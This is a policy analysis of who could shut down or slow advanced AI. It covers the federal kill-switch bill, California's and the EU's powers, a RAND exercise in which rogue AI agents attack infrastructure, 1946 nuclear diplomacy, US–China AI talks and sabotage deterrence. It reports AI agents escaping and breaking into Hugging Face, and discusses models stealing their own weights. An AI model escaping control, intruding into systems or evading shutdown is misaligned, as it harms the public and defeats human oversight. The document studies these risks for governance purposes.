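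The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation. Trump is more likely to resist. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a state order that took an American model offline worldwide would be an obvious target.

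An order from California could have worldwide effect, as Lutnick's did, because several of the largest labs have their head offices in the state. California would not need authority over a data centre in Texas if it could give a binding order to the people who control the software running there.

### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, powers over general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a group the law presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took nearly four times as many.

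Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a model's provider, test the model, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also make the provider restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue), whichever is higher.

The Commission would normally take at least weeks to act. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts. The Commission can shorten or skip this step if the matter is urgent, but nobody has to obey within hours, the way Anthropic did in June. The law also exempts most research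 and testing done before a model goes on sale, so it would be hard to use against an agent that escaped from a laboratory.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | European Commission |
| What they must show | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | A breach of the law, or a serious and substantiated risk |
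| When the company must act | As soon as practicable, even if it appeals | At once, unless a court suspends the order | Normally after 10 working days or more to respond |
| Status in December 2026 | Introduced, lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it | Not yet law | In force |

### Objections to a kill switch

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal website Lawfare, argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down, and when a shutdown would be justified. The federal bill does name one Secretary to make the decision, and it sets a deadline for each step of an appeal. California's recommendations are less clear about which official would sign the order.

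The scope of a shutdown is harder to settle, because thousands of businesses may build on one model. An order that stopped it would also stop their products, including any that a hospital or a power company relied on. The bill includes gentler measures for this reason, but its emergency power lets the Secretary choose from them without starting with the mildest, as California's would. The federal bill's trigger also covers both a model that steals its own weights and one that merely pursues a trivial unintended goal. Congress could narrow it by also requiring a risk of serious harm.

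Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that officials could misuse a kill switch and that it could give people a false sense of security. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models illustrates the first worry, because the government was also fighting the company over military contracts. But the government acted without a kill switch law. Lutnick's letter did not have to name an incident, and he did not have to explain it to Congress. A law that required both would leave officials less room to act on a grudge than they have now, if it replaced the improvised powers instead of adding to them. The federal bill does not limit the use of export controls against a model, so a hostile administration could choose whichever power had fewer conditions.

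Thierer's second point is harder to answer. The bill applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or a similar mechanism. That may not include a company that only publishes its model's weights, and such a company could not recall them anyway. A Chinese lab with no American business could ignore the order. Supporters can fairly reply that the best closed models are the most likely to do something new and dangerous, so the power to stop them is worth having. Even so, the bill is not a reason to spend less on protecting hospitals and power stations from attack.

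Colgan and colleagues complain that lawmakers neglect how to carry out a shutdown order. The federal bill would partly address this by requiring companies to maintain the means to obey and officials to check that they had. California would go further and make developers demonstrate that their shutdown works. Neither bill helps with Colgan and colleagues' example of a mid-sized firm running an adapted model in rented space. The firm earns too little for the federal bill to cover it, and it offers the model to nobody else. An order to the original developer would achieve nothing, and the federal bill puts no duty on the landlord.

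The federal bill's timetable is also odd. It would give the Secretary 90 days to require companies to build a shutdown capability, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for building one. Companies would therefore be designing the capability three months before the government published its standards.

### An attack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how officials might behave before they know whether an AI is responsible. RAND ran the two-hour exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor, and had to recommend a response to the President. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including several who had held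 very senior posts, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In the first half, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attacks. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their goals were unknown.

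The players' advice in the first half depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had, they thought the United States needed China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. The government could not easily prepare to fight China while asking it for urgent technical cooperation, so any wrong guess would have been damaging.

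The players called measures that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack "no-regret" options. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have entered, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating a data centre is the closest of these to a kill switch, and it does not require knowing which company's model is inside.

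The players also liked the idea of a wider shutdown, but they doubted that the government could carry one out. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They had no list of infrastructure to unplug, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also worried about what a shutdown would do to the economy. Any order would have to go through the companies that made and ran the machines, some of them abroad. Several players thought that physical switches would have to be built into the equipment, because an attacker might have taken over the software.

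After the second briefing, players in every run wanted to attack the rogue agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run they pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate any of this. Players in two runs discussed what to ask of the public, and some favoured encouraging people to destroy dangerous machines. Others objected that people might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage.

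RAND built uncertainty about the attacker into the first half of the exercise, so it was almost certain to show that attribution matters. The scenario was also extreme, and the players had two hours to think about it. The responses they favored under each theory are more informative, because they show that uncertainty about the attacker could misdirect the response as well as slow it. The real case in July 2026 supports the concern about delay. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion days before anyone had traced it to OpenAI, and during that time the Secretary would not have known which company to send an order to. California's proposed power has the same weakness, since an official must still know which model to stop.

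Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with players who can trace an attack quickly. If the players then agree on a response, faster attribution may be more useful than a new legal power. Otherwise, giving someone clear authority to decide would help more.

### Whether any of these powers could slow AI down

The federal bill would permit an emergency stop but not a conditional slowdown. The Secretary could act only after an incident, and only against a company whose model was involved. The order could keep that model off until the danger had passed, but the company could go on training a successor to it, and its rivals would carry on as before. The bill mentions limits on computing power only as a way to restrain a model already running.

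The European Commission could come a little closer. It could keep a model off the European market until the provider reduced a risk, which resembles the condition Lutnick set for Fable 5. The provider would have a strong reason to comply because the market is large. But this would delay one product in one market, and the provider could keep developing the model in the meantime.

One of California's recommendations could restrain AI development itself by letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's office defines as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Officials could impose the cap before anything went wrong, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI research. But if the legislature adopted this definition as written, a company might avoid the cap by having one engineer approve each step. A limit on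 the computing power used for automated research would be harder to evade, and the state could use the disclosures to check compliance. Labs outside California could still continue, however, and labs in the state might move the work elsewhere.

Klaassen and Frazier cite another bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development. They also cite a September poll in which half of American adults said that development should be paused. Trump has called the demand for a slowdown a "conspiracy", and if he vetoed the bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to pass it.

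## Rival states and joint control, 1946 and 2026

A pause passed by Congress would bind only American companies. President Trump objects to slowing down partly because the United States is ahead of China, so a lasting slowdown would probably need an agreement between the two governments. In 1946 the United States made a larger proposal, to hand its atomic monopoly to an international body. The proposal failed even though a single government held everything that was to be handed over.

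### The offer to give up the bomb

Scientists were asking for international control of atomic energy before anyone had tested a bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how international control became American policy within two years. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a plan for it late in 1945, after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and a month later Byrnes set up a committee to work out what the United States should propose there.

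The committee's report of March 1946 is named after Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who would soon run the American Atomic Energy Commission. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted it. They started from the view that inspection would not be enough, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess its owners' intentions.

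The report proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. A government running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for. Countries could still have power reactors, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured". Specialists wrongly believed that this would make the fuel unusable in a bomb.

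The consultants also planned for the scheme's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if each government seized the plants on its own soil, none would be far ahead. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in phases, and could go on making bombs until the Authority existed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, changed it before presenting it in June. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and said that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. His version returned mining and refining to private companies. The Soviet Union would have to allow a survey of its resources at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered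 a plan that reversed this order.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The international Authority | The Authority, with private firms mining and refining | National governments |
| American bombs | Handed over in phases once the Authority exists | Given up last, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
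| Punishing violators | Not specified | Swift, and no veto | Under each country's own laws, and the veto stays |

The two governments' underlying dispute was over who would take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, Washington could have learned where the Soviet mines and factories were, then withdrawn and kept its bombs, an option Zaidi and Dafoe call a hidden American veto. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs and then relied on Soviet courts to punish Soviet officials who built one.

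Baruch put most of his effort into abolishing the formal veto, which probably had no strategic value. If a great power broke the agreement, the only serious response was the threat of war. No voting rule could stop the other powers from making that threat or force them to carry it out.

Neither side was trying very hard to reach agreement by then. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 Truman's administration had given up whatever hope it had of a deal and kept talking for propaganda. The Soviet Union wanted to embarrass the Americans and to learn as much as it could about their programme. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred sharing even information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked.

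In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, because the plan was worthless without the Soviet Union.

Because the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, Truman could offer to give up its entire arsenal, about nine bombs at the end of 1946, without first persuading a rival company or an ally. But he also needed the Soviet Union to agree, and it was already working on its own bomb. A country that expects to have a bomb within a few years has little reason to admit inspectors in return for a promise.

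Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure to agree on joint control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. The United States and the Soviet Union had clashing interests around the world, and their mistrust had been growing since early 1945. On that view, even a better offer, such as the original Acheson–Lilienthal plan, would have failed. But historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, and this was only one episode, in which a single large shock might have changed the outcome.

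The episode is also somewhat encouraging, because a proposal that would have sounded absurd in 1944 was official American policy by 1946, with support from people who cared mainly about national power. Zaidi and Dafoe think such support may be essential to any scheme of this kind, but they found that support for the 1946 plan was thin and sometimes cynical. Historians disagree about Baruch's own motives. Some think he wanted to protect American industry and avoid being a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and at least one thinks he designed the plan to be refused.

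### What joint control would involve now

No government could make an offer like Baruch's for AI, because none owns the best models. The American or Chinese government could at most promise to restrain its own companies, and the other would want to verify that it had.

Checking compliance would be harder than it was for the bomb, because a training run looks much like any other work in a data centre. Zaidi and Dafoe also argue that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has enough to retaliate after an attack. AI has no obvious equivalent, so neither side could be confident that it had enough. In favour of an agreement today, they point out that the rivals of 1946 had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. They wrote that in 2021, and relations between Washington and Beijing have been difficult since.

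Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up biological weapons in 1972, but both had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large biological programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency mostly inspects regional powers, and the great powers have never accepted anything as intrusive.

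Inspecting AI could also destroy some of its capabilities, because a hacking tool, unlike an artillery shell, is of little use once a rival has seen it. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore want governments to reconsider the 1946 idea of having one international organisation control the most advanced work. They think this would need less intrusive monitoring than limits on every country, though governments would lose some sovereignty. They do not claim to know which approach is most feasible.

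### The US–China dialogue of 2026

Washington and Beijing have taken much more modest steps. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and China then announced that the two governments would hold talks on it. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that China gave no time frame and the United States issued no similar statement. Instead, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

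The talks began in September as part of trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the first dialogue took place during the eighth round. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced more talks by or in November, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their accounts differ on what to call the subject of the talks. The White House said that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin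 from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, which stops short of adopting the term.

The governments also described the talks differently. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI worldwide. Bessent listed dangers the two countries might handle between themselves, such as uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

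The incident channel is the more concrete of the two commitments, but InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, points out that the White House announcement gave no starting date and did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

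Those thresholds would give different results for the Hugging Face break-in, which involved extensive unauthorised access and no known physical harm. Governments also could not send a warning through the channel until they had received it themselves. Triolo says that both countries would first need laws requiring their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold, and probably technical staff. If the victim had been Chinese, Washington could not have told Beijing who was responsible until OpenAI traced the attack, and Beijing might have spent a week suspecting the US government.

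Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of rented American chips. China objected to the rule. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

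It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue had already begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. United Daily News later reported that they had confirmed 27 November for the next round. On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

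None of the topics Bessent or Guo has named would limit how fast either country builds AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1946.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

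Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have written the treaty that the two governments are not discussing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop building more capable general-purpose AI until they knew how to do so safely, and people could go on using today's systems. The draft works in four steps:

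1. **Limit training.** Governments would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². Meta used about 38 times the upper limit to train Llama 3.1 in 2024.
2. **Gather the chips.** As in Barnett's plan, inspectors would monitor large groups of chips and track new ones. The draft sets the threshold at more than 16 H100 processors, or the equivalent.
3. **Restrict research.** Governments would forbid work that moved AI towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect, since better methods could achieve the same result with less computing power.
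4. **Enforce the limits.** Member states would use inspections and their own intelligence services to find violations. They could respond with sanctions and, in extreme cases, with sabotage or military force against the equipment, including in countries that had not joined.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense arithmetically. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its theoretical top speed, so 16 of them would need about two years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden group of that size could do little damage before someone found it. But a hundred such groups would need only a week if they could work together without losing any speed. Connecting them over the internet would slow them by an uncertain amount. The 25,000 chips that smugglers may have sent to forbidden destinations in three months of 2025 could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 11 hours at top speed.

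The most serious objection is that great powers do not accept this kind of inspection or give up a technology they think will decide wars. Like Baruch's plan, the draft would also ask the trailing country to stop while it is behind. China might suspect that the United States wanted to freeze its lead, and American officials would worry that China was catching up at a secret site.

MIRI replies that superintelligence isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense. If nobody can control it, the country that builds it first loses as much as everyone else, so neither rival needs a substitute for it. A halt is also easier to share than the 1946 plan, because both countries would stop at the same time and neither would have to destroy a finished arsenal first.

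That reply works only on governments that believe the danger is real. Trump and Xi both say that humans must stay in control, but Trump also calls the technology "almost completely good". MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. The objection about inspection would partly remain even if both governments were frightened, because each would need to know that the other had stopped, and counting chips is only a partial check.

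### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states could restrain one another without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

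*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger them all. Rivals would therefore try to stop any state from building it. AI projects are vulnerable because a rival could steal information, bribe staff, corrupt a training run through hacking, attack the power supply or cooling, or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every government knows this, none will make an all-out bid for superintelligence, because it would expect the bid to fail.

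Simple arithmetic shows why rivals could be expected to escalate by stages. Let p be the chance that a project will give its owner lasting dominance, and suppose a rival would count that outcome as a loss of 1,000. A covert hack might remove a fifth of the danger at a loss of 2. It is worthwhile if 0.2 × 1,000 × p is more than 2, so p need only be above 1%. A missile strike might remove nine tenths of the danger but bring a loss of 300 through retaliation, so it is worthwhile only if p is above a third. The numbers are invented, but any reasonable choice would make hacking worthwhile at a much lower p than bombing.

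It would also make hacking worthwhile against projects that are very unlikely to produce superintelligence. There could be a lot of sabotage in a world that relied on this kind of deterrence, and victims could not always tell an attack from a fault. To keep the sabotage from getting out of control, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to put large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few people.

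Critics mainly object that nobody would know when to act. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state that wanted to stop superintelligence would have to act on its estimate of what a rival's training run might produce. It could wait until it was too late, or strike too soon and perhaps start a war with a nuclear power over an ordinary commercial model. Other states could also miss an advance in method, since it might need no new building.

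Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states have long practised deterrence with vague limits, and that a large project has too many staff and too much equipment to hide from a determined intelligence service. They also say that projects are vulnerable to sabotage whether or not anyone likes it. This is their strongest point, because governments could already sabotage one another's data centres. But it also means they are partly describing the current situation, in which companies are still racing.

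Because the threat needs no common authority, it fits a world without a custodian better than MIRI's treaty does. But someone in each country must be able to order the sabotage and be believed when they threaten it. The threat is also aimed at a country that pulls ahead, so if American and Chinese labs advanced together towards systems that neither could control, neither government would have an obvious leader to attack. Wang himself wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, VOA reports.

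MIRI's proposed treaty resembles deterrence through sabotage in that both end with attacks on data centres if everything else fails. Unlike deterrence, the treaty would also set an agreed line that countries must not cross and provide inspectors to establish whether one had crossed it.

### Whom a US–China agreement would bind

If Washington and Beijing did agree to limit training, the agreement would cover most of the world's computing power but leave out several of the companies and governments that control the supply of new chips.

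| Who holds the leverage | Effect of a US–China agreement |
|---|---|
| American and Chinese AI labs | Bound, if each government can compel its own companies |
| Data centres in the two countries | Bound, with roughly 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset |
| Nvidia and China's own chipmakers | Bound |
| ASML, TSMC, and the Korean and Japanese suppliers | Outside it, though American export rules reach many of their sales |
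| Data centres in other countries | Outside it, except when they need new American chips |
| Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model | Outside it |

The "if" in the first row matters more for the United States than for China. Beijing showed in 2026 that it could keep its companies from buying H200 chips that American rules allowed them to import. No American statute clearly lets a President halt a training run, and a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If Trump announced a limit on his own authority, a lab could challenge him in court, as the steel companies challenged Truman in 1952. A lab might prefer to comply, but Beijing would be unwise to rely on that.

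Countries outside the agreement would matter more over time. A lab that wanted to escape a joint limit could move its work to a third country, where only its need for new American chips would restrain it. Two governments in full agreement could close that route by refusing to supply chips to that country, but they would have no similar way to restrict open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

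The chip suppliers are a harder diplomatic problem. The Dutch have already refused to let Washington decide what ASML may sell, and they would have little reason to accept the same instruction from Washington and Beijing together. Taiwan is harder still, because any system for tracking chips from TSMC's factories needs the Taiwanese government's help. Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would not sign an agreement that treated Taiwan's government as an equal party. The two states could leave Taiwan out and let the United States deal with TSMC separately, but then China would have to trust an American count of the chips.

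## What the cases show about one decision-maker and many

The table applies the three tests of reach, authority and willingness to all seven cases.

| Holder | Reach | Authority | Willingness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Truman, 1945–49 | Every atomic bomb, though there were few | His alone, apart from Britain's veto until 1948 | Kept the bombs and tried not to use them | No atomic attack after Nagasaki, and few concessions from rivals |
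| Howard Lutnick, US Commerce Secretary, June 2026 | Two Anthropic models | Legally doubtful, but Anthropic obeyed within hours | Ready to act for a few weeks | Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days, then back with conditions |
| Managers of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Their own models and machines | Complete inside each company | Paused for days or weeks after accidents | Training resumed, and rivals kept releasing models |
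| US utilities and officials | One building's grid supply, but not its generators | No clear power to order a fast cut | Unknown | No known attempt against an AI |
| United States, Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | Most new advanced AI chips, but few of those already installed | Each licenses its own exports, and US rules also apply abroad | Ready to restrict China, but not American labs | China has fewer of the best chips, and smugglers supply some |
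| Officials named in shutdown laws and bills | One model at a time | In force only in the European Union | Unknown | American proposals not yet law in December 2026 |
| US and Chinese governments, 2026 | About 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset | Firm in China, uncertain in the United States | Neither wants to slow down | Talks and an incident channel, but no limit on development |

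In the AI cases, the holders of leverage who could stop the most have been the least willing to do it, partly because they would lose more. A company loses little from a short pause, but a government that ordered a national halt would give up the growth of a whole industry and perhaps its lead over a rival.

Truman is the only single custodian in the table, which is too little evidence to settle whether AI needs one. The answer also depends on whether a task needs every party to cooperate or only one to act.

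### Tasks that need everyone and tasks that need one party

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists had usually assumed that people's contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities. In a weakest-link task, the community gets only as much as the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. In a best-shot task, it gets as much as the largest contribution.

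In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett applies these ideas to countries. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link task, because the disease survives if one country fails to eliminate it. Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot task. Americans paid for and developed the polio vaccines, and the whole world now uses them.

Shutting down every running copy of a dangerous AI is a weakest-link task, since one operator who refuses or never gets the message keeps the AI running. Stopping the supply of a critical part is a best-shot task if one supplier can do it alone.

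Suppose several operators receive a shutdown order, and each independently complies with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them comply is 59% with 5 operators, 35% with 10 and 12% with 20. For a 90% chance that all 20 comply, each would have to comply with a probability of about 0.995.

If any of 4 suppliers could halt chip production alone, and each would independently do so with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The suppliers are therefore far more likely to succeed than the operators, even though each supplier is much less reliable, because only one of them has to act.

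The real chip supply chain is less favourable. ASML or TSMC could halt it alone, but if one of the three memory makers stopped, the other two would try to fill the gap, so all three would have to stop. With the same 0.3 for each company, the chance of a halt somewhere along the chain is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.3³) = 52%.

Even that overstates what could happen quickly, since chip factories could run for a year or more after ASML stopped. Without ASML, the chance falls to 32%, and nearly all of the remaining chance depends on TSMC.

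### Why the odds depend on incentives

So far the probabilities have been fixed, but a holder's willingness to act depends on what it expects the others to do. Hirshleifer showed that people tend to contribute too little to a public good under any of these rules. He also showed that the shortfall is milder in weakest-link tasks, where nobody can shirk and still enjoy the result, and worse in best-shot tasks, where everyone can hope that somebody else will contribute.

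Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who contributed in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theory.

The same method works for the suppliers. Suppose a halt is worth 1 to each of the 4 suppliers, and any supplier that carries it out loses 0.343. A supplier that acts always gets 0.657. One that waits gets 1 if another supplier acts and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally good when there is a 0.343 chance that none of the other three acts, which happens when each holds back with probability 0.7. Each supplier therefore has a 30% chance of acting, as before.

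A single such supplier would be certain to act, because it gains more than it loses by acting and has no one else to rely on. With 2 suppliers, the chance that at least one acted would be 88%. With 10, each would rely more on the others and hold back 89% of the time, so the chance would fall to 70%. Adding suppliers would always make a halt more likely if their odds stayed at 0.3, but it makes a halt less likely when each can leave the job to the others.

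This is the best argument for giving one holder control of a chokepoint, but it assumes that the holder would gain more from a halt than it would lose. Barrett notes that this was true of the United States and the polio vaccine. It is much less likely to be true of Taiwan, which would lose much of its most important industry to reduce a danger shared by the whole world.

When no country gains enough to act alone, several can share the cost, as European governments did to build the CERN physics laboratory. Under the treaty that protected the ozone layer, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and after 1990 rich members covered the extra costs that poorer members faced in giving up harmful chemicals. A government that wanted the Dutch to stop ASML's sales to China could offer to replace the lost revenue.

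Smallpox eradication shows how much incentives matter in a weakest-link task. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last country had a very strong reason to finish, because nobody would then need to be vaccinated again. Outside aid of about $100 million over a decade helped bring benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year. Even so, the programme only narrowly succeeded, according to a history that Barrett quotes.

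The last AI company to keep running would have the opposite incentive, because it could have the whole market.

Punishing such a company or country is also harder when there are many participants. Barrett argues that a threat works only if those who make it would be better off carrying it out. Two countries that share a lake can each credibly threaten to resume polluting it if the other cheats. When many countries have an agreement, abandoning it to punish one cheat hurts them all, so the cheat can expect the others to keep to it. A pause among 20 labs would have this weakness as well as the 12% odds.

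### What shared alarm changes

Holders of leverage over AI watch the same incidents and read the same reports, so their choices are unlikely to be independent. The table keeps the average odds at 0.9 for each operator and 0.3 for each supplier, and varies how often they all decide alike.

| | Each decides independently | All decide alike half the time | All always decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
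| All 5 operators comply | 59% | 75% | 90% |
| All 10 operators comply | 35% | 62% | 90% |
| All 20 operators comply | 12% | 51% | 90% |
| At least one of 4 suppliers acts | 76% | 53% | 30% |

If the parties' choices are linked, a shutdown that requires all of them is more likely to succeed, because their refusals coincide instead of blocking it on many separate occasions. Linking makes a task that requires only one party less likely to succeed, since four suppliers who always make the same choice are no better than one.

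A frightening event would also raise the odds that each one acts. If it made each operator 99% likely to comply, all 20 would do so 82% of the time. If it made each supplier 80% likely to act, at least one would do so 99.8% of the time. Hirshleifer thought weakest-link conditions explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. But he was writing about people facing the same danger at the same time. A break-in that alarmed Washington might look to Beijing like an American problem, and the two governments' choices would then be nearly independent again.

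People also tend to become alarmed after the harm has happened. In 2026, OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had escaped. If everyone becomes willing to act only once a disaster is under way, humanity's leverage may be strongest when a shutdown can no longer undo the damage.

### False alarms

A group in which anyone can act alone will sometimes act when nobody should. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several well-meaning people who each judge independently whether some step would benefit everyone. Each is as likely to underrate the step as to overrate it. But if any one of them can take it, the decision rests with whoever rates it most highly, and that person has probably overrated it. The more people there are, the larger that person's error is likely to be.

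One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only about four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good.

If each of N holders would independently act wrongly in a scare with probability p, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 10 holders and a probability of 0.05, that chance is 40%. Over three such scares in a year, it rises to 79%. The holders need not be careless for this to happen, since each would be right 19 times out of 20.

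Bostrom and colleagues say that the problem is milder when people can undo the mistake. Lutnick's order in June may have been a false alarm, but customers had Fable 5 back within three weeks. If Taiwan wrongly stopped making advanced chips for the world, the economic damage would be far greater, and other governments would be slower to believe its next warning.

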